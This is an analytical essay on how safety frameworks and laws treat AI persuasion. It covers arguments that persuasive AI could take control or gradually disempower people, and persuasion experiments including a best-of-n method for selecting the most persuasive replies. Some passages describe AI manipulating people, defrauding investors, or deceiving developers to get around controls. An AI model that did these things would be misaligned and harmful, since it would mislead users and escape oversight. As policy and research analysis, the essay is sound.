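A company that signs the code must work out how its model could cause each named risk, test the model, and define measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, keep monitoring after release, and report serious incidents. OpenAI has signed, but its governance framework of May 2026 has no tiers for manipulation, so it is not obvious how the framework meets the code. OpenAI prefers monitoring after release, but that does not replace the assessment the code requires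 beforehand.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers also apply to companies that did not sign the code, because the duties come from the Act.

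Persuasion can in principle stop a release in Europe, but the company first judges what is acceptable, and the code sets no numerical threshold for unacceptable manipulation. A regulator who disagreed with the company would have to argue about tests that researchers are still developing.

### Anthropic and the American states

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, has focused on chemical and biological weapons and on AI that could automate AI research. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but that it did not yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 but did not add a persuasion threshold. Like OpenAI, it instead forbids election interference and influence operations in its usage policy.

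Google DeepMind also considered the science immature, but it set a provisional threshold. Both choices have some merit. A commitment that nobody can measure may become a formality or lead a company to withhold a harmless model. But having a threshold gave Google DeepMind a reason to recruit hundreds of participants and publish its findings. Anthropic has signed the European code, so it cannot avoid the question entirely.

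California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, but the incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

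Theft includes theft by false pretences, so a narrow range of persuasion could qualify. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent talks 100,000 people into investing an average of $12,000 each in a company that does not exist. The losses would total $1.2 billion, and the scheme might qualify if the authorities treated all the frauds as one incident. If a criminal closely supervised the agent, the scheme would fall outside that part of the definition. A model that talked a million people out of voting would not qualify at all, regardless of the effect on the election, unless deaths, injuries or financial losses followed.

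SB 53 also covers models that deceive their own developers. A developer must report such deception if the model uses it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's research category for models that undermine safeguards covers similar behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. The harm could come from weapons of mass destruction, or from a model acting without supervision in a way that would amount to a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or to soliciting one. A model that incited a riot without supervision could have met this definition if the riot caused that many casualties.

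But the bill held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the person's conduct. Persuasion nearly always causes harm through another person, so these conditions would have applied in almost every case. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

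Neither state sets a level of persuasive ability at which a developer must stop. The laws don't require a company to include manipulation in its published framework, but a company that chose to include it would have to follow that framework.

### China and the international report

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It is voluntary guidance, not Chinese law. Its 2025 version lists large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It justifies this list by citing threats to public health, national security and the stability of society.

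The framework sets two lines, yellow and red, instead of a single high threshold. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone between the lines, it should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development or release. When the two organisations tested leading models in 2025, none crossed a red line, but most fell in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively.

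These results resemble the Medium scores OpenAI gave its own models. But a Medium score did not delay a release, while the Chinese framework calls for extra precautions at a comparable level. Much of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous current models are comes from where each framework sets its first threshold.

A test based on stability may cover persuasion that most democracies would want to protect, because honest criticism of a government can threaten stability as much as a deceptive campaign can. The European definition is somewhat safer because it refers to distortion and to fundamental rights, although it also lists persuasion as a means of distortion.

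The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classifies influence and manipulation as malicious uses of AI, along with crime, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It finds that in experiments AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that documented use for manipulation is not yet widespread. It treats risks to human autonomy separately, as a systemic risk. The report sets no risk thresholds, so a government can accept its whole account of manipulation without concluding that manipulation should delay a model's release.

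### Why the classifications differ

| Body | Separate category? | Harm that counts | Consequence of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No, since April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None for persuasion alone |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, exploratory | "Severe" harm, without a number; may include harm to democracy | No outside release until a governance body accepts the safety case |
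| Anthropic | No | Chiefly harm from weapons and from AI that humans fail to control | None for persuasion alone |
| EU code | Yes | Distortion of beliefs or behaviour that could undermine democracy or rights | No release unless the company judges the risk acceptable; the Commission can intervene |
| California | No, but some fraud and extortion may count | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one listed incident | No automatic halt; the developer must follow its own framework |
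| New York (from 2027) | No | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| Chinese framework | Yes | Threats to health, security or social stability | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled access; red: suspension |

Frameworks that set a threshold in deaths or dollars tend to exclude persuasion, because someone has to trace how changed beliefs would lead to a war, a massacre or a financial crash through many people's independent decisions. The causal chain can be much shorter when a framework counts harm to rights, democracy or social stability in itself.

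California's threshold for deaths and serious injuries is a small fraction of OpenAI's, but its law would still normally exclude an election campaign that a model had corrupted, because it covers only listed types of incident. The law also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which is a further obstacle because persuasion usually works through many conversations over months.

The broader definitions also have a drawback, because the harm they cover is harder to measure. Evaluators can count fifty deaths, but two reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a model had seriously damaged a democracy, or even whether it had manipulated anyone. OpenAI's rule is clear but leaves out most political harm. Google DeepMind and the EU include that harm but have not explained exactly how much of it should stop a release.

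None of these categories fits value drift well. Google DeepMind's level concerns misuse, which implies that someone is using the model for a harmful purpose, and the European definition of manipulation requires a strategic distortion. A slant spread across millions of ordinary conversations meets neither condition if nobody intended it. European developers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, so drift could still count under the Act's reference to society as a whole. But a company would first have to recognise drift as a risk, and the code contains no definition of it to test against.

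## Theoretical arguments for a sudden or gradual catastrophe

A company that classes persuasion with biological weapons needs to explain how changing people's minds could lead to catastrophe, but the frameworks contain very little explanation. Forecasters and philosophers have explained this more fully. Some describe a sudden route, in which a person, a state or an AI system becomes so persuasive that it gains lasting control over others. Others describe a gradual route, in which nobody seizes control, but beliefs and values shift until a society can no longer correct its course.

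### The sudden route

The argument for a sudden catastrophe has three premises:

1. AI systems can become much more persuasive than the best human persuaders.
2. Such an ability could give whoever holds it decisive influence.
3. The result may be irreversible.

Any of these can fail even if the others hold. An AI with superhuman persuasive ability might never find an audience, and one that won a national election might lose the next.

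Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known forecast of superhuman persuasion in October 2023, two months before the company published its first framework. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). His post gave no reasons. If superhuman persuasion does come first, people will face it as a danger in its own right and a separate category makes sense, but it will be one of many dangers if it arrives with AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything.

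Linch (2026) makes the fullest case in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, another article for Forethought. Linch argues that AI persuasion could soon go well beyond the human range, and that it would then be a key ability in many of the most likely ways for AI to take control from humans. Linch uses "superhuman" to mean substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, not able to hypnotize people into obeying. This makes the premise easier to believe, but it also makes the danger less automatic, since even Clinton could not get his health-care reform through Congress.

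Linch has also moved away from Altman's ordering. New evidence in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research made Linch think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI research was fully automated.

### Honest persuasion as a lower bound

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI could become very persuasive without trickery. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it is in their interests, which is easiest when it is true. An AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself. Manipulation could only add to this ability, so honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be.

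Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The post carried almost no formal power. But many senators sat on committees they didn't much want, and Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. He learned what each senator needed, arranged the swaps, and earned favours in return. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but this made little difference. A capable AI could keep track of far more people than Johnson could, and so find far more deals.

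True evidence does not guarantee a good outcome for the listener, because the persuader chooses which evidence to show. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) models this problem with an AI adviser that knows the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The human tries to answer correctly, while the adviser's objective is to get the human to answer yes as often as possible. The adviser commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the human takes that rule into account when answering.

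Suppose that 30 of every 100 investment offers are good, and that an investor accepts any offer with at least an even chance of being good. Without advice, the investor declines all 100 and is right 70 times. Now an adviser recommends all 30 good offers and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Each recommended offer has an even chance of being good, so the investor accepts all 60. The investor is right to accept the 30 good offers and to decline the remaining 40 bad ones, which again makes 70 correct decisions. The adviser has raised the number of acceptances from 0 to 60 without making the investor better off. The paper proves that, in general, when the questions are independent of one another, the adviser's best strategy leaves the human no better off than with no advice.

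Johnson's trades were better than this, since senators got seats they preferred. But an AI that never lied could still gain a lot of influence while doing its listeners little good.

### Prior beliefs and the possibility of a ceiling

The same example shows how prior beliefs limit a persuader. If only 5 offers in 100 are good, the adviser can win at most 10 acceptances, because at least half of the recommended offers must be good. If 60 are good, the investor already accepts everything, and the adviser adds nothing. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws the same prediction from economic theory, that persuasion most affects people whose beliefs lie between these extremes. Prior beliefs also mattered a great deal in its experiments, though the listeners were other language models. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) adds that further disclosure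 cannot leave an audience knowing less than it already does. New facts released during a campaign therefore cannot take away what voters learned from living under earlier governments.

These limits assume that listeners reason well and know what the persuader is doing. An investor who took every recommendation to mean "good" would accept every offer the adviser chose to recommend. Prior beliefs protect a wary audience from an honest persuader, but they offer much less protection against a trusted assistant whose slant nobody has noticed.

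Persuasion may also have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In an interview with EFF, a digital rights organisation, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubted that any "magic piece of text" could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. He and Sayash Kapoor predicted in 2025, in a passage quoted on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* predicts that models will become more persuasive in the near future, but also notes that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits.

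Evolution may already have brought humans close to the limit of persuasive ability. A contributor to *slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reasons that persuading others has long helped people to reproduce, whereas proving theorems has not. Computers should therefore overtake humans at mathematics long before they do so at persuasion. The contributor has doubts about this, since language models already argue rather well. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that evolution should also have made people hard to talk into important actions during short encounters with those they don't trust. That argument doesn't cover an assistant that someone has used every day for two years and may trust.

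The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts the persuasion prediction among those that events have already falsified or soon will falsify. That seems premature. Models now beat expert humans at shifting opinions on policy, but people give up nothing by stating a new opinion. Models also beat professional fundraisers at raising money, but Linch points out that those donations were fractions of a pound. Neither result shows that AI can get people to do something seriously against their interests.

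Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that harmful persuasion has a ceiling without refuting Binder. Such a ceiling would rule out the model that OpenAI's old Critical level described, which could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Binder's persuader, a new Lyndon Johnson with a million clients, would still be possible because it only ever asks people to do what benefits them.

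### From persuasion to decisive influence

A speaker in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls influence over people "foundational" to other AI risks because many of them, including loss of human control, depend at some point on a person agreeing to do something. If that is right, persuasion makes other dangers worse even if it never causes a catastrophe on its own.

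In support of the stronger claim, Binder argues that power could become concentrated without anyone being fooled or acting irrationally. Each person who trades with a helpful AI may gain from the deal and still wish the AI were less powerful. But anyone who refuses gives up that gain and barely slows the AI's rise, because everyone else keeps trading. The argument therefore avoids the usual difficulty of explaining why millions of people would let themselves be talked into something terrible.

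Influence can also spread through what people expect of one another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Someone who started a rumour that the bank was failing would only have to change what customers expected each other to do, not what they wanted. A small persuasive effect on each person can then have a large effect on the group.

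Limited attention, which Tadepalli also stresses, is the objection with the most evidence behind it. It is a strong objection to scenarios that rely on sending unwanted messages to strangers, but a much weaker one to Binder's persuader, because people seek out a system with a reputation for solving their problems. It is also weak when the audience is a few powerful people who already take advice from AI.

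Rival persuaders are a better protection in that case. Competing AIs would have to offer people better terms, and a person might have their own AI to examine the offers. Binder doubts that the competition would stay even. A slightly better system could find better deals and use the proceeds to pull further ahead. That may happen, but it depends on how AI markets develop, which persuasion experiments can't test. If several companies' models stay close in ability, the case for decisive influence is much weaker.

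A commenter on another LessWrong post, *powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive*, asks what catastrophic thing an AI would convince people of that human advisers would not. Nobody seems to have given a very specific answer. Leaders have always had bad advisers and persuasive ones, but a human adviser misleads one government at a time. An AI model that many governments consult could mislead them all in the same week. The commenter thinks the problem is how to make advisers that people can trust, and that "persuasion" is the wrong name for it.

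### Whether the result would be permanent

Persuasion can do permanent damage even if it wears off. A person who regrets a decision a month later may already have signed a treaty or given up an office. Measurements of how quickly opinions return to normal are therefore weaker evidence about lasting harm than they appear, because they don't show what people did in the meantime.

But the most consequential decisions usually take many people and a lot of time. Parliaments vote more than once, courts can overrule governments, and successors undo what their predecessors did. Persuasion may bring someone to power, but it is rarely enough to keep them there. To make a result permanent, a persuader would have to turn influence into something that lasts after people change their minds, such as control over money, force or the rules. How a persuader would do this is the least developed step in the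 argument.

Besides a takeover, Linch describes two harms that could occur without a single dramatic moment. Very persuasive AI could spread false beliefs that leave people less able to handle the arrival of more powerful systems, or it could entrench preferences that people would not have reached through better reflection.

### The gradual route

Altman described a gradual version in October 2025, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI models might "accidentally take over the world" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). He suggested that if everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from them, it might subtly convince people of something without intending to. Cowen replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade. "I hope you're right," said Altman. Cowen's experience is relevant, but a professor has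 only a few hours a week with students, who also listen to other people, whereas everyone in Altman's scenario talks to the same model.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A decisive catastrophe results from an abrupt, large-scale event. In an accumulative catastrophe, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

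Her illustration is set in 2040, when manipulation by AI assistants has made rational public debate nearly impossible and each successful manipulation leaves people more open to the next. Mass surveillance, unemployment, insecurity and rights violations have also worsened. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order or cooperate across borders.

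Manipulation contributes to this catastrophe by making recovery harder, not by triggering it. That role is plausible but hard for a safety framework to handle. OpenAI asks for a causal path from a capability to severe harm. Here the path includes four other problems and a power cut, and no test of a single model would reveal it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her account is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to warning signs and critical thresholds. But she leaves others to locate those thresholds. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one with temporary troubles.

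### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose control without any collapse. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can do most of what people do, people lose much of their leverage, and institutions have one less reason to keep them content.

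Culture works in a similar way. Ideas have always needed human minds to carry them, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as a rough guardrail. Once AI systems can create, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human communities to carry it. AI could also produce and test new ideas much faster than societies develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", such as the habit of distrusting spam.

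Problems in one area can worsen those in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend that money on influencing politics and public opinion. Protective measures can also backfire, because a state that regulates AI's effect on culture gains power over what its citizens think. People and institutions can cause all of this by following their ordinary incentives, without a plot by an AI or anyone else.

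Persuasion is only one part of this argument, which rests mostly on AI replacing people. Even if chatbots never changed anyone's opinion, a state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes might still stop listening to them. Evidence about how persuasive AI is would therefore support or rule out only that part of the argument.

Jedlička accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group of considering only feedback that makes things worse. In Jedlička's view, people notice what is happening to them, organise, reject technologies they feel are being forced on them, and start conflicts that change the course of history. The accusation is slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more of it, and Kulveit's group expects societies to develop defences, but too slowly. Still, neither shows that resistance would usually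 fail. Jedlička doesn't predict a calm future, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause a severe social rupture.

### When small influences add up

For AI conversations to change a whole society's values, four conditions have to hold together.

Small influences on many people add up to a large shift only if they push in the same direction. If a chatbot moves each of a million users one point up or down a scale at random, the average will typically shift by about a thousandth of a point. If it moves them all the same way, the average shifts by a whole point. Using several companies' models may not prevent a shared direction, because developers train on overlapping text, some of it written by other models. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. After people wrote about it widely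 online, a few lines of prompting could bring out the same personality in unrelated models from other companies.

New influence must also arrive faster than old influence fades. One conversation a year would probably have little lasting effect, but many people talk to an assistant every day. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected lasting relationships with humanlike systems to make those systems more persuasive. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that friends and partners probably influence people far more than strangers do, so AI could have a large effect on opinion without superhuman skill if people spend enough time with it.

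Opposing influences must be weak for people's views to drift. A user whose chatbot leans one way may have a sister, a newspaper and a trade union that lean the other. Drift becomes more likely if AI replaces those sources, or if they rely on the same models.

Finally, people must lose the ability to notice the change and correct it. This condition separates a catastrophe from a passing fashion, and it is the hardest to establish. People whose values have drifted will judge the drift by their new values. If everyone who uses the technology drifts together, they may have nothing to compare their values with except old books and people who never used it.

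### Whether value change is bad

Drift matters more to a society that has postponed its hardest decisions about values. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) include digital minds, the governance of space and the lock-in of values among the challenges that advanced AI will bring. They ask which of these challenges could wait until a well-behaved superintelligence can help. Some cannot wait, because they arise early or the chance to deal with them ends early.

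Postponing a question is often wise, since people may know more later, but it means relying on whoever answers it then. If their values drift in the meantime, they may give a worse answer and see nothing wrong with it. Altman told Cowen that he did not know what he would ask a finished and tested superintelligence to do. If people like him work that out later with AI's help, any slant the AI has will affect their answer. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could argue persuasively for a mistaken moral view, and no experiment would expose the mistake.

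One objection is that values have always changed, often for the better. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to most earlier cultures. If any departure from present values counted as harm, slaveholders in 1750 could have objected to abolition on the same grounds. Anyone who calls a change bad therefore needs a standard other than present disapproval.

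Human welfare is one possible standard for comparing cultures. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still use it, even though culture shapes what people want. It works well for hunger and violence, but less well for the questions a society is most likely to have postponed, because people disagree about what a good life is.

Linch's reference to "a better reflection process" implies a different standard, based on how a change came about. A change is suspect if people would reject it after learning what caused it and hearing the best case for the other side. An evaluator can apply this standard without knowing which values are correct, but it also makes much of ordinary life suspect, since few people have examined what they absorbed from their parents or from advertising. To argue that AI drift is a special danger, a critic would have to show that it is more uniform than those influences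 or harder to escape.

### What evidence would count

The premises need different kinds of evidence, and a single persuasion score is relevant to only a few of them. Permanence is especially hard to study because by the time anyone observed it directly, it would be too late to act. Researchers can only look for signs that societies are getting better or worse at reversing mistakes.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
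|---|---|---|
| AI can far surpass the best human persuaders | Models beat top negotiators and organisers over weeks, on decisions that cost people something | New models stop improving at about the level of good professionals, even with more time and information |
| Superhuman persuasion brings decisive influence | The side with the better AI keeps winning against wary opponents who have AI of their own | Rivals, warnings and independent advice cancel most of the advantage |
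| The result may be irreversible | Persuaded leaders make commitments that their successors cannot undo | Institutions catch and reverse such decisions in time |
| Small influences share a direction | Models from different companies lean the same way, and their users follow | Slants differ and cancel out across the population |
| Influence arrives faster than it fades | The gap between users and a control group keeps growing over months | The gap levels off or closes despite continued use |
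| Opposing influences are weak | Heavy users consult fewer people and other sources | Users compare sources, or react against the slant |
| People cannot notice and correct the change | Users and auditors miss a slant even when they look for it | Surveys or journalists expose a slant, and companies remove it |
| The change is bad | People reject their new views once they learn where those came from | People still endorse them after hearing the opposing case |

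## Experiments on how far AI conversations change minds

Researchers can test whether AI persuades people better than other people do, though they can't stage an AI takeover or fifty years of value drift in a laboratory. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. About a year later, in June 2026, another study found that models changed people's opinions more than elite debaters, including four world champions, did.

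The meta-analysis found AI to be 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people on average, a gap that chance could easily explain. About three-quarters of the variation in the seven studies' results came from real differences between the studies. Hölbling and colleagues suspected that the model, the design of the conversation and the subject all contributed. The average can be near zero even if AI does much better than people in some settings and much worse in others.

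Early experiments also left it unclear whether a conversation was more persuasive than a static message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried two techniques that ought to make AI more persuasive on controversial American issues: tailoring the message to the reader and drawing the reader into an exchange. Neither clearly beat a generic message. A much larger study later found that tailoring added very little but conversation added a lot.

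### What makes a model more persuasive

That study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges, or about nine minutes. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

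The researchers then compared several possible sources of persuasive power, including model size, which they measured by the computation used in training. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasive effect. But two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation.

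Training specifically for persuasion also made models more persuasive. The team used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

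This is a problem for any rule that relies on testing before release. A developer could test an open model, find it only moderately persuasive and publish it, and someone else could then make it 50% more persuasive. OpenAI partly anticipated this in its 2023 framework, which called for tests on a version trained for the misuse in question. But frontier safety frameworks cover a company's most capable models, so they would not cover a model like this one, which is small enough to run on a student's computer.

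Personal information made less difference than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that included nine further details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. The result is reassuring about political microtargeting but not about long-term use of an assistant, since one that someone uses daily may have far more information about them.

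The instructions given to the model mattered more. The researchers tried eight strategies, and the best was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories, both did worse than the plain instruction. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

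### Voters and campaign advertisements

A voter's choice of president should be harder to change than their opinion on a policy they have barely considered. David Rand, a senior author of the study just described, tested this with another team during three national elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release for their paper in *Nature*, they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and asked how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. The researchers had told it to be respectful and rely on facts.

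In conversations about policy, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, a co-author told Science in Poland. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing side moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The smaller American effect fits the theory that firm prior beliefs limit how far people can be persuaded, since nearly all American voters in 2024 presumably already had an opinion of Trump.

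The American effects were about four times as large as those of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. But other researchers had measured the advertisements' effects, on different people and in different years. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the two more directly by testing both in one experiment.

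In an August 2025 experiment, participants were randomly assigned to watch a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds, talk with one of four chatbots, or watch something unrelated as a control. The video and the chatbots all argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. These changes in the share of supporters are not comparable with averages on a 0–100 scale, but they are more useful to a campaign.

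The researchers planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed viewers a blank page. They instead took the video's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants, which gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration result is therefore the only direct comparison, and it compares a minute of video with a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. A campaign can show a video to people who would never spend that long talking to a chatbot.

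Models seem to have improved. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, with Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 6,157 people, this time without a video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 18.7% of participants relative to the control group, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. Claude's lead over GPT-5 is within the margin of error, but its lead over Grok exceeds that margin on the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise. Grok 4 had scored very well on a broad test of expert knowledge a few months earlier, so a company cannot assume that a model's general ability shows how persuasive it is.

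The chatbots were also much better at moving people towards the Democratic position on both issues than towards the Republican one. If this is because models argue one side better, millions of conversations could push people in the same direction, which is one of the conditions for value drift. But each chatbot argued against whatever its participant already believed, so the two groups started with different views. Conservatives in this sample may have been easier to persuade on these two questions.

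### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

None of these studies shows how AI compares with skilled persuaders who have a reason to try hard. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues made a great effort to recruit such people. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders tried to win over 6,923 participants in 18,978 conversations.

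In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals. Software then matched them with either an AI model or a human persuader who was online, without telling them which. The two exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to use facts and evidence.

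| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | No preparation; £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice; £24 an hour and bonuses | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance; £140 an hour and prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, eight hours of paid research; £30 an hour and bonuses | 8.3 | 4.6 |
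| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further eight hours with a coaching tool; same pay | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 people and lasted three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000. This was probably close to the fairest test of human ability in this format, although the researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better.

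The researchers estimated each person's effect separately, because an average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. The most persuasive person was a coached debater, with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an AI average of 13.9. The estimation method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates appeared significantly higher than AI's, but chance alone would have produced about sixteen.

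Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the human's group. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking with Claude, and those who donated gave more.

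Linch objects that people were giving away fractions of a pound. That applies to both sides of this comparison, so it doesn't explain why AI did better, but it does limit what we can infer about larger requests. People may give up part of an unexpected bonus because the case sounds reasonable, but they would probably think longer about a monthly payment from their own bank account.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

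In the first experiment, AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. To remove this advantage, the researchers limited some of the AI models to human speed and length in the second experiment, and those models had no lead over the coached debaters.

Coaching the human debaters had achieved much less. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any stage. They gained about one point, too little to rule out chance.

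Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed and length matter because they let AI make more claims. On average, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across thirteen combinations of experiment and persuader, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. It was also a better predictor than the number of words when the researchers considered both together. Participants' impressions fit this explanation too. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, and had a smaller effect on how well understood they felt.

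The explanation is probably right, but two findings suggest that it is incomplete. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but was only as persuasive as the debaters. The debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or because listeners responded to something else.

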